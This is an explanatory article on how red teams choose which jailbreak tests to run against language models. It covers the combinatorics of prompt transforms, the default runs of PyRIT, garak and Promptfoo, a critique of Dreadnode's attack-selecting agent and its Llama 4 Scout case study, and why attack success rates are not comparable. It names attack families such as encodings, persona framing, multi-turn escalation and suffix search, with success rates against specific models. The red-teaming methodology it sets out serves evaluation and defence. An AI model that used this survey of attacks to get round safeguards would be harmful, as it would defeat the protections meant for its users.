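# Choosing which jailbreaks to test when there are more than a red team can run

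## What a jailbreak test consists of and how the number of possible tests grows

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply to whatever a user types. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and many add filters that block dangerous questions or answers. The training and filters are the model's safeguards. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to give help its safeguards should have prevented.

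The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies jailbreaks as direct attacks, meaning that the attacker is the person using the model. Prompt injection is usually indirect. An attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of its user's. NIST's glossary also includes a direct form of prompt injection, so "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap in some of the literature.

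Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, with permission, to find failures before others do. *Against The Achilles’ Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a controlled process that model developers typically run themselves, though government institutes and outside specialists do it too. A red team may be one person or a whole department, since the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the search for weaknesses be systematic.

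People publish new jailbreaks and combine old ones faster than any red team can implement, run and score them. Each team therefore tests a selection, and what it can conclude about a model depends on how it chose the tests.

### The parts of one test

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, reduces a test to three operations. A transformation T turns a harmful request q into an attack prompt p = T(q). The model M returns a response r = M(p). A judge J then compares the response with the original request, and the attack succeeds if J(r, q) = true. The judge receives q rather than p because the attacker's aim may no longer be clear from the wording of p.

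The requests usually come from a fixed public list. Three common lists are AdvBench, with 520 harmful behaviours, HarmBench, with 510, and JailbreakBench, with 100, according to *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, an audit of such benchmarks by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026). An ordinary safety test sends the requests unchanged and counts how often the system misbehaves. A jailbreak test measures how much more often it misbehaves under attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, treats safety on plain requests and resistance to attack as separate properties, since two systems may score alike on the first and differ widely on the second.

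The next part of a test is the attack, which is described using four terms that are easy to confuse. In a translation attack, for example, the prompt is one exact text, with a particular request, language and wording. The prompt transform, which some tools call a converter, is the reusable operation "translate the request into language X", which a program can apply to any request. The technique is the general idea that a model's safeguards may hold less well in languages that were rare in its training data. The search procedure is the method for choosing what to try next. It may go through a list of languages in order, or use each refusal to reword the request until a version gets through.

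*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division. It describes every attack by its carrier, which is the way it packages the request, and separately by its search strategy. Some strategies produce a single prompt. Others generate many candidates and keep the best, or adjust the prompt by internal rules without querying the target. The remaining strategies revise the prompt based on the target's response, and an attack that uses one of them is called an adaptive attack. Any search of this sort needs an attempt budget, which limits the number of attacks the evaluator may try on one request.

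The target is often more than a bare model. Xu and colleagues sort defences by the place where they act:

- a filter on the user's input
- safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that an operator puts before every conversation
- extra safety training of the model
- intervention while the model is generating its answer
- a filter on the finished answer.

An attack that gets a dangerous answer from the model still fails against the system if the last filter deletes that answer. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model and defences.

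The response may be one message or a conversation. In the multi-turn tests in *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the program sends prepared messages in order and adds each real reply to the history before sending the next. The judge must reach one verdict over all the relevant turns.

The judge may be a person, a set of rules or another language model. Lin and colleagues report that some researchers check for stock refusal phrases, while others have a model read the answer. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of requests attacked, that the judge marks as successful. These two shares can differ widely. If an evaluator tries ten attacks on each request and exactly one of them works each time, the ASR is 10% of attacks but 100% of requests.

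### The number of possible tests

Evaluation software makes the parts of a test interchangeable. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a framework in which a user can add a new harm, attack or judge and combine it with everything already there. An attack library, a collection of implemented techniques that a team can run from one tool, offers the same convenience. The number of possible tests is then a product:

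tests = attacks × requests × models × defences × repeats

Suppose a library holds 450 prompt transforms, as one existing toolkit does, and a red team wants to try every transform followed by a different one. There are 450 choices for the first and 449 for the second, which makes 202,050 ordered pairs. The order matters because translating a text and then encoding it gives a different prompt from encoding it and then translating the result.

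| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| Ordered pairs of transforms (450 × 449) | 202,050 |
| on 100 harmful requests | 20,205,000 |
| on 4 models | 80,820,000 |
| with and without one added defence | 161,640,000 |
| 10 repeats of each | 1,616,400,000 |

The third line's total of about 81 million calls counts each test only once. At ten calls a second, those calls would take about three months, not including the time for judging. Attackers also combine more than two transforms. The 28 attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) range from single mechanisms to complex combinations of several strategies. With 450 transforms, there are about 90.5 million ordered triples, even before multiplying by the number of requests.

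Many of the pairs would be useless, because two transforms in a row may garble a request so badly that no model could answer it. But even if 99% of the pairs were useless and the team somehow knew which ones, testing the remaining 1% on the 100 requests and four models would take over 800,000 calls.

Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that a team that tested each attack on one model, and each model with one attack, could not reliably infer the other results. They ran 13 attacks on ten models released from 2023 to 2025, which newer models have since replaced. A search guided by the probabilities a model assigns to its next words succeeded on 99% of attempts against DeepSeek-v3 and 5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A method that hides the request inside an innocent-looking task succeeded on 86.5% and 79.5% of attempts against the same two models. The search was the more successful attack on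 DeepSeek-v3 but rarely worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so neither model's results would have predicted the other's.

A defence's effect also depends on the attack. On an older open model from Mistral, one filter cut the success of an attack based on random perturbations by 98%, but it cut the success of an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt by only 25%.

Ordinary techniques work on some requests and fail on others, so the choice of requests matters. It would matter less if attackers always had a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain (evaluators set their own threshold for "most"). Each test also needs repeating because both the target and the program that writes the attack may behave differently from one run to the next. Xu and colleagues had each method write ten prompts for each of twelve questions. The task-hiding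 method both succeeded and failed on every question, so a single try on any of them could have had either result. The probability-guided search had mixed results on only one question.

The first factor in the product is also larger than a list of named techniques suggests. In FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), evaluators run and score variants, each of which is a technique or combination of techniques with every setting fixed. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) treats each named attack as a family of variants. These may succeed on different requests, so even the best variant's success rate can understate what an attacker could achieve by trying them all.

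No one runs every possible combination. Evaluators can instead report coverage, which is the share of distinct technique classes that they tried or, by a stricter definition, found to work.

### The cost of inventing a technique and the cost of evaluating it

Jailbreaks are very easy to pass on. The 28 attacks just mentioned came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, expert red-teamers at the British and American government institutes for AI safety, and published research. All of them are templates, though the 19 that use ciphers also need an encoding scheme, and none needs a language model to construct it. Finding them may well have taken skilled people a long time, but once an attack has been found, anyone can publish it by posting a paragraph.

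Wu and colleagues list what an evaluator must extract from a published description of a jailbreak before using the method: the mechanism, the conditions under which it applies, the order of the operations, and whether later messages depend on the target's replies. If the method builds its prompts by search, copying an example prompt provides none of this. Fang and colleagues add that papers sometimes omit details such as how often the program retried or how the model sampled its words.

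The new implementation then needs checking against the original results. When Wu and colleagues rebuilt six published methods with their partly automated system, the average success rate was 72.65%, against 72.86% in the original papers. The averages were close because large errors cancelled out. Results for individual methods ranged from 34 percentage points too low to 37.5 points too high, so a team that had rebuilt only one of the six could have been badly misled about how well it worked.

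The next step is to run the attack, and the tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) and time this takes vary widely. On a small open model from Meta, Xu and colleagues measured an average of about 890 tokens for the attack that used the fewest and 444,000 for the one that used the most. Time per attack ranged from about 10 seconds to 668. A person or a model then has to judge the outputs. Automated systems now do part of the implementation, but running the attacks and judging the outputs still take time and compute.

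In the worked example, adding one transform to the 450 already in the library creates 900 new ordered pairs. Testing those pairs on 100 requests and four models takes 360,000 more calls, even though the new transform may have been only a few lines in a forum post. When a developer replaces one of the four models, the old model's results no longer apply to what people are using, and a quarter of the grid has to be tested again.

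Xu and colleagues describe a related imbalance, in which an attacker needs only one way in but a defender has to anticipate all of them. Similarly, a red team needs only one confirmed success to show that a model has a weakness, but a claim that the model resists jailbreaks depends on attacks failing across the whole grid, including the parts nobody ran. The shortage of testing therefore weakens claims of resistance the most.

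### How fast new techniques appear

The number of red-teaming papers grew steeply at first. Lin and colleagues found one in February 2022 and one in August 2022. The monthly counts from January 2023 to March 2024 were 2, 4, 2, 2, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15, 32, 46, 26, 34, 57 and 31. The quarterly total rose from 8 in the first quarter of 2023 to 122 in the first quarter of 2024. These counts include papers on defences, benchmarks and surveys as well as attacks, so they measure activity in the field more than the supply of new jailbreaks.

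Iyer and colleagues made a newer count using papers from a database of language-model security research. They used a model to extract every attack that could be carried out on a deployed system and to record whether the paper presented the attack as its own.

| Period | Papers describing attacks | Attacks presented as new | Share of all attack mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2023 | 3 | 11 | 52.4% |
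| Jul–Dec 2023 | 42 | 68 | 26.9% |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 74 | 101 | 19.1% |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 120 | 142 | 14.7% |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 183 | 235 | 16.8% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 182 | 259 | 17.9% |
| 2026, to 10 April | 259 | 357 | 20.4% |

The last row covers little more than three months, but its total already exceeds that of every earlier full half-year. These totals include prompt injection and some other attacks, though jailbreaking is the largest category. The database's owners do not publish their rules for including papers, so part of the rise could come from more thorough collecting. The database is also far from complete, and held only 8 of 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey.

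Other counts give quite different totals, depending on what they include. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) counts 1,352 publications for 2025 alone, down from the year before but up roughly threefold since 2022. Its search terms include "profanity" and "hate speech detection", so it also counts many publications that aren't about jailbreaks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) searched only four leading AI conferences and the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers on language processing. It found 433 papers and kept 76 after screening.

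Researchers often rediscover an attack with slight changes or give it another name, so Iyer and colleagues could merge the 6,366 mentions of attacks they found into 2,521 groups. One well-known method, which searches for a string of characters to add to a request, appears under 29 names in 376 papers. Most mentions only cite earlier work, so the fact that just 18% concern an attack presented as new is limited evidence of repetition. The types of attack are better evidence, since 2,360 of the groups fit into 401 types, about six to a type, and 60 of the types hold ten or more groups each.

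Many new jailbreaks are probably close variants of old ones. That would help a red team only if attacks of the same type broke the same models on the same requests, so that running one of them was enough. A classification based on how papers describe their attacks doesn't show whether this is true.

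## A toolkit with 450 prompt transforms and an agent to choose among them

An attack library saves a red team from implementing each jailbreak itself, but the team still has to decide which parts of the library to run. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, argue that growing libraries have made this decision harder, because the operator, the person running the tests, has to understand each added technique before choosing. They propose handing many of the choices to an AI agent, a language model that can run software and work through a task in several steps. All three work at Dreadnode, the company that builds the agent and the library it uses, so they have an interest in recommending it.

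### The library and the operator's choices

Dreadnode's library holds more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms and 130 scorers (its name for judges). Most of the attacks are adaptive searches, which use the score of each response to write the next prompt. Some transforms follow a fixed rule, such as an encoding, so they run fast and always give the same result. Others call a language model, for example to translate the request or recast it as an appeal to authority. Their output is more natural but can vary between runs.

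Four of the library's attacks are for older kinds of machine learning, such as image classifiers, and some of its transforms alter images or audio or target agents that browse the web. The 202,050 ordered pairs calculated earlier for 450 transforms are therefore an upper limit for a target that reads only text. Dreadnode also took some of its transforms from PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit, so adding up library sizes would count some techniques twice.

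Suppose an operator wants to know whether a company's customer-service chatbot would help someone write malware. Without an agent, the operator first picks an attack. One that builds up over a long conversation won't work if the chatbot doesn't retain earlier messages. The operator then sets parameters, such as how many times to refine the prompt and which models should write the attacks and judge the answers. After that, the operator chooses the transforms and their order. The operator also chooses a scorer, which may be strict or lenient about answers that refuse but include some useful background.

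If the attack fails, the operator has to work out why. The technique may not suit this target, the search may have been too short, a transform may have garbled the request, or the chatbot may really be resistant. Each explanation calls for a different next test, and the ASR doesn't show which one is right.

Dheekonda and colleagues argue from experience and did not measure this workload. Dheekonda helped write PyRIT and an earlier Microsoft tool for attacking machine learning systems. Their argument is plausible, but it applies only to operators who make the choices themselves. A library with a good default selection can grow without adding work for people who accept the default.

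### What PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo run by default

Dheekonda and colleagues compare their agent with three widely used tools, PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo, and object that these require operators to write code, set parameters and read through output files. All three tools now also offer ready-made selections of attacks, which matter most to newcomers. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, writes for developers who have only just come across the word "jailbroken" and want a simple way to test a model on their own hardware. These readers will probably run the tool's defaults.

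PyRIT packages its tests as scenarios, each of which combines attack strategies, a dataset of requests and a scoring method, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*. Strategies and datasets are separate settings in Microsoft's *Common Scenario Parameters*, so an operator can change how the attacks run without changing what they ask for. An operator can also run a scenario with its default settings, which Microsoft intends to take "almost no effort".

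In December 2025, Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan* listed a scenario with 23 strategies, grouped as easy, moderate and difficult, that ran only the easy group by default. Another scenario, according to Microsoft's example code from November 2025, took four of HarmBench's 510 requests at random unless the operator supplied others. A test that small can show that the tool is working or that a model has a gross weakness, but four failed requests are very little evidence of resistance. Microsoft may have changed these defaults in version 1.0, a reorganised release that Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates to July 2026.

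NVIDIA's garak runs far more, with over 190 probes in December 2026, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. A probe combines a technique with the prompts to send. Only some probes are jailbreaks; others check, for instance, whether a model repeats its training data or invents software packages. By default, garak runs every probe marked as active and collects five responses to each prompt.

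The default settings in NVIDIA's *Configuring garak* include none of garak's separate prompt transforms. Garak tests several encodings with their own probes, but it doesn't apply them to the prompts of its other jailbreak probes. The default run therefore covers many single techniques but leaves out most combinations of them.

NVIDIA also offers Auditor, a service built on garak. Its default run makes about 29,000 requests, according to NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, which would take about 48 minutes at the ten requests a second assumed earlier. The defaults marked in NVIDIA's *probe reference* show one way to keep the number down: for three search attacks, Auditor sends prompts that the search produced in advance instead of running the search live. One default probe writes new attacks during the run to provoke toxic language, but most of the default jailbreak prompts are fixed.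 A model could resist the saved prompts from a search attack and still fail when that search is run against it directly.

garak's maintainers rank its probes in tiers for operators who can't run everything, and NVIDIA's *garak.probes._tier* offers the tiers as a convenient answer to "What probes should I run?" A probe ranks higher if failing it points to a security risk, if systems are commonly set up in a way that makes the weakness exploitable, or if it tests resistance to adversarial prompts. The maintainers don't count offensive or otherwise unsafe content as a security problem in itself, so a team worried mainly about harmful advice might want a different order. They say encoding probes will generally belong in the third tier, but the probe reference puts most of them in the second and a few in the first. The tiers depend on judgement about what matters to a typical user, and the maintainers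 say a probe's importance depends on the case.

In Promptfoo, plugins write the harmful requests and strategies deliver them. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* listed 157 plugins in February 2026. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* has a table of 33 strategies, including one that sends the request unchanged and three for building or combining strategies. An operator who combines strategies has to specify the order.

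The table lists each strategy's cost and an estimate of how much it raises the ASR. Most encodings have a low cost and an increase of 20–30%, while most multi-turn attacks have a high cost and an increase of 70–90%. This is more useful than a bare list, but a single range per strategy can't be right for every target, given how much Xu and colleagues' results varied between models.

Like Dreadnode, Promptfoo lets agents choose the attack. It advises that most users need only two strategies for "comprehensive coverage": an agent for single messages and an agent for conversations, both of which adjust their attacks to the target. But the default in Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* leaves out the conversation agent. It runs the unchanged requests, the single-message agent and a strategy that chains published jailbreaks, with five tests per plugin, all in English.

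Promptfoo's adaptive strategies also normally stop once they get a harmful answer. That saves money if the aim is to find a weakness, but it identifies only one technique that worked and doesn't show how many others would have.

| Tool and date of documentation | Library | Default run | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT, one scenario, December 2025 | 23 strategies | The "easy" group | Moderate and difficult strategies |
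| garak, 2026 | More than 190 probes | All active probes, five responses per prompt | Inactive probes and separate transforms |
| Auditor, 2025 | garak's probes | About 29,000 requests | Most live searches |
| Promptfoo, 2026 | 157 plugins, 33 strategies | Three strategies, five tests per plugin | Conversation attacks and languages other than English |

A model that "passed a scan" may have resisted a few easy attacks in PyRIT or thousands of mostly fixed prompts in garak. A reader would need to know the tool, its version and which attacks were selected to tell what the model had resisted.

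### What Dreadnode's agent does

The operator types a goal in ordinary language, such as finding out whether a particular model will write malware. The agent collects the context of the assessment, including anything already tried in the session, and uses a language model to choose an attack. It then writes a Python program that combines the attack with transforms, a scorer and the models that will write and judge the prompts. The operator can read the program to check the agent's choices, change it, and run it again later.

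How much the agent chooses depends on the operator's instruction. In Dheekonda and colleagues' first example, the operator names the attack, the target and the number of rounds, so the agent mainly does the programming. In some follow-up examples, the operator also names the next attack or transform. Elsewhere, the operator says only that single messages have failed and asks for something that works over a conversation.

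The agent can recommend an attack when operators don't know which to use. For an unfamiliar target, it suggests starting with either of two methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. If single messages fail, it suggests escalating gradually over a conversation. To find many kinds of weakness, it suggests a search for varied failures. It recommends specific attacks for reasoning models and for agents with tools. Dheekonda and colleagues say that the advice draws on past runs, query budgets and the target's characteristics. But the published examples would fit in a short lookup table, and they don't show that applying them requires a language model.

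The agent then runs the program, monitors its progress and collects the results. The platform records every prompt, response and score, so the operator can trace a reported failure to the conversation that produced it.

It then gives each result a severity label based on the type of goal and a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied. A leaked password with a score of at least 0.9 is critical, while a biased job advertisement with the same score is high. Lower scores get less severe labels. The label doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain from the answer, because a fully compliant answer can still be wrong.

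The platform also tags results using five compliance frameworks, which are lists of AI risks, attacks or safety practices. Two come from the security foundation OWASP, and one each from NIST, Google and the research organisation MITRE. The platform assigns tags by the type of goal and attack. This saves paperwork for a team that has to report in those terms, but the tags add no evidence about the model, and a report with tags from all five frameworks may still rest on a handful of techniques.

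Finally, a person can review the results. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that a language model judge may misread an answer, for instance by counting a partial answer with safety warnings as a full jailbreak. Reviewers can change the outcome or severity and record their reasons, and the platform recalculates the totals. Reviewers can also ask the agent for another round of tests without describing the target again.

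### The Llama Scout case study

Dheekonda and colleagues tested the system on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2025. They used 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. The agent ran three attacks: a tree search, a graph search and a conversation that escalates gradually. It combined them with four transforms (two kinds of persona or role-play framing, a change of language and an encoding) and ran them with no transform. Another model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attack prompts and judged the answers.

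The study took about three hours and involved 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 individual trials. No one wrote any code. Dheekonda and colleagues report an ASR of about 85%, but their own breakdown of outcomes gives a lower figure:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85% matches the number of "findings", 573, divided by the 674 attacks. Only 421 attacks ended in a jailbreak or partial compliance, so at least 152 of the findings must have been refusals. Exactly 152 findings have the label "low", which covers scores from 0.3 up to 0.5. It seems that the headline figure counts every answer that scored at least 0.3, including answers that the same platform classed as refusals. If only full jailbreaks count, the ASR is about 60%. (How far any such rate supports comparisons between attacks is a separate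 problem.)

The rates for the three attacks are also hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 85%. Dheekonda and colleagues give 100% for the graph search and the conversation attack and 96% for the tree search, and no weighted average of those rates can be below 96%. The separate rates may be shares of goals on which an attack succeeded at least once, while the overall rate is a share of attacks.

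The results by transform are more informative. Both persona framings had a reported ASR of 100%, compared with 80% for no transform and 75% for the encoding, so adding a transform could help or slightly hurt. But even the "no transform" attacks used one of the three search procedures. The case study has no results for the 68 goals sent as plain requests, so it's impossible to tell how many of the harmful answers Llama Scout would have given without any attack.

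### Whether the agent turns weeks into hours

Dheekonda and colleagues say the case study "directly validates" their claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours. They measured the three hours but not the weeks, since they didn't time a person or team doing the same assessment with another tool. They attribute the short duration partly to the limited set of attacks, transforms and goals, and they estimate from their company's own work that the agent needs days for a full assessment.

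The time the agent saves also depends on what the operator would otherwise do. Writing a set of tests by hand could well take weeks, while garak's default scan starts with one command and Promptfoo's basic process takes three. The agent offers more than a fixed scan because it can take a goal specific to one product and follow up on a partial success, but it probably saves much less time compared with these tools than with programming everything from scratch.

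Dheekonda and colleagues cite one comparison between people and automation, from an earlier study that two of them co-wrote. In 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants on 30 challenges, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. This is some evidence that automation helps, although participants who automate may also be more skilled. It doesn't show that an agent chooses well from a library, which is a different task from carrying out an attack quickly.

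There is no direct evidence on that point. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent's choices with an expert's, and they report no comparison with a default or random selection either. The case study doesn't settle the question, because the agent made its main choice at the start, when it picked three attacks from more than 45 and four transforms from more than 450. It then ran most of what it had picked, with 674 attacks out of 1,020 possible combinations of three attacks, five transform settings and 68 goals. Nobody ran the remaining attacks and transforms on Llama Scout, so a random selection might have done worse, equally well or better.

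Llama Scout was also too easy a target for telling a good selection from a mediocre one. Even the weakest transform setting had a reported ASR of 75%, so almost any choice would turn up plenty of failures. The choice of attack made more difference to the number of trials needed. The tree search averaged 25.4 trials per goal, against 9.4 for the conversation attack and 8.6 for the graph search, and it was also the least successful of the three by a small margin. Yet it is one of the two attacks that the agent recommends for a first look at an unfamiliar model. The only published results don't support that advice, though one target isn't enough to show that it's bad.

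A harder target would be a better test of the agent. The example instruction above targets Claude Opus 4.6, a later model from Anthropic, but the case study has no results for it. Success on Llama Scout shows that the agent can assemble and run working attacks on a weakly protected model, and that this model had serious failures in 2026. It is little evidence of what the agent would find in a current system with several layers of defence, where most attacks fail and a poor choice could use up the whole budget.

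The agent's clearest benefit is that it takes over programming and record-keeping, so an operator can spend more time deciding what to test and reading the answers. Selection is still necessary, because at the case study's rate of roughly 2,600 trials an hour, trying every ordered pair of 450 transforms once on 100 requests would take about eleven months for a single model.

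## Why published success rates cannot rank the attacks

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that choosing the attacks with the highest published attack success rates (ASRs) is often a mistake, because two papers can use the term for quantities that aren't comparable. This objection applies to anyone who uses ASRs to decide that one attack is better than another, but not to a red team that only wants to show that a model has a weakness.

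### What an ASR estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate to a result from a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one, doctors use those rates to estimate survival among future patients. Similarly, an evaluator who runs an attack on 100 requests usually wants to estimate how likely it is to succeed on requests of that kind in general.

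This probability has no definite value until the evaluator specifies a threat model, which has three parts:

- success criteria, s, which settle whether a given response to a given request counts as a failure of the safeguards
- a distribution of goals, D, which is the population of harmful requests that the evaluator cares about
- conditions, C, such as how many tries the attacker gets and whether the attacker can see the model's internal workings.

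For a single try, the success probability α is the chance that the response counts as a success under s when the request comes from D and the attacker works under C. Evaluators can't observe α directly, so they use a judge in place of s and a list of requests in place of D. The ASR is the share of requests on the list for which the judge reports a success.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The first is conceptual coherence: the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail this requirement. The second is measurement validity: each ASR must be a sound estimate of its underlying probability. Collecting more data reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a biased judge or make an incoherent comparison coherent.

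### One try against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example of incoherence from an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023. Huang and colleagues' own method had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89%, compared with 31% for an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request.

Huang and colleagues' method changes how randomly the model picks its next word. They generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to evaluate. The string search ran for 500 steps on each request, but the judge evaluated only one response, to the final string.

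An attack that works on 1% of independent tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Huang and colleagues' method may still be better, but the two ASRs don't show it. A fairer comparison would have tested 392 of the strings the search produced along the way.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran an experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They used the same 100 MaliciousInstruct requests and the same 49 settings, but took 49 responses to each request under each setting, about 240,000 per model. On the 13B model, the chance that a single response succeeded stayed around 20% under almost every setting. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

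The extra randomness made success less likely on many requests. On others, it raised the chance from near zero to a small one, and 49 tries were often enough for one to succeed. The settings themselves did make some difference on the smaller 7B chat model, where the single-response success rate rose more clearly.

In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks. They sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with highly random sampling, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best jailbreak had an ASR of 88% on this model and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that many of the jailbreaks did no better than repeating the unmodified request.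 Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting this baseline alongside any best-of-many-tries result.

Many of the 160 requests weren't harmful, so the 83% doesn't mean that the model gave dangerous help on 83% of harmful requests. One was a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy from around the time of the study, and found one clearly forbidden, seven borderline, and two clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR of over 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took it as evidence that OpenAI's ban wasn't working. This is a failure of measurement validity, because the ten requests didn't represent those that the policy forbids.

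### How tries add up when requests differ

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 5% and K = 50, this is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Two papers could therefore report attack success rates of 5% and 92% for the same attack if one measures success per try and the other counts any success in 50 tries.

The 92% assumes that every request has the same 5% chance. Real requests differ, and an average of 5% can arise in many ways:

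| Chance per try on 100 requests | ASR, one try | ASR, at least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on all 100 | 5% | 92% |
| 10% on 50, zero on the rest | 5% | 50% |
| 50% on 10, zero on the rest | 5% | 10% |

Repeating an attack can't help on a request where it never works, and adds little where it already works most of the time. So for a given average success rate on a single try, the success rate over many tries is always lower when some requests are harder than others.

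It also prevents anyone from reliably converting one kind of ASR into the other. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* gives a formula for estimating the chance of success per try from the best-of-K result, but warns that it assumes identical tries. For the table's second row, the formula would give 1.4% instead of the true average of 5%.

A better conversion needs the number of successes on each request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1, to the spread of difficulty. If its two shape parameters are a and b, then for large N:

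ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − c × N^(−a), where c = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers, and c doesn't depend on N. When a is small, the attack has almost no chance of succeeding on many requests, so the ASR approaches 100% slowly. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR after 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

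Which of two attacks ranks higher can also depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text had a lower ASR than another attack on one try but a higher one by 15 tries. A red team would need to know how many tries it can make before it could say which attack was better.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a much stricter measure, counting a request as a success only if the attack works on all k tries. An attack with a 90% chance per try is practically certain to work at least once in ten tries, but has only a 35% chance of working all ten times. The first figure suits an attacker who needs one answer, while a team measuring the attack's reliability would use the second.

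### Errors by the judge

Even with the same requests and the same number of tries, the judge can change the ranking. Suppose the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures (its false positive rate). For single tries, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR is:

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true success probability of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. At the rates Promptfoo gives for this example, the judge correctly flags 76% of successes on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of failures, for an ASR of 46%. On the second system, the rates are 90% and 30%, for an ASR of 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it. The same can happen with two attacks on one system, for example if one tends to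 produce garbled answers that the judge mistakes for harmful ones.

False positives matter more when an attack gets many tries. If a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly marking each failed try as a success, independently of the others, then 392 failed tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one false success.

Many early judges only checked for stock refusal phrases. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, re-examined a translation attack with a reported ASR of 43% on GPT-4 and found that the answers were generally empty or incoherent. Their judge, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal 0 and scores any other answer from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing it is.

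Souly and colleagues then compared judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks. A judge that looked for refusal phrases overstated the average score by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also ranked the attacks partly backwards: its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlations were 0.85 and 0.90 for StrongREJECT's two versions and 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier. A team that used the refusal-phrase judge to choose attacks could have done worse than one that chose at random.

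Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on models that are now obsolete and scored the results with their own judge. Only two jailbreaks averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. Taking the highest-scoring jailbreak for each request gave an average of 0.95, so the model was still very vulnerable to an attacker who could try all 37.

Part of the explanation was that jailbreaks made the models less capable. Souly and colleagues applied the jailbreaks to a model without safety training and to harmless exam questions, so that refusals couldn't affect the results. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* later tested eight jailbreaks and also found a consistent loss of usefulness. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found the opposite for more recent models, so a team can't assume that a successful jailbreak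 today gives poor answers.

Newer judges still give different verdicts on the same responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges' verdicts with human ones on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task recognised 97% of the harmful answers, while three general chat models recognised between 6% and 65%. An attack's ASR could therefore differ about tenfold depending on which chat model judged it.

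*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to test four specialised judges and found that they did little better than chance. In one comparison, correcting for false positives moved the attack with the highest attack success rate to last place. That attack could make up to 10,000 tries per request, which gave the judge many chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

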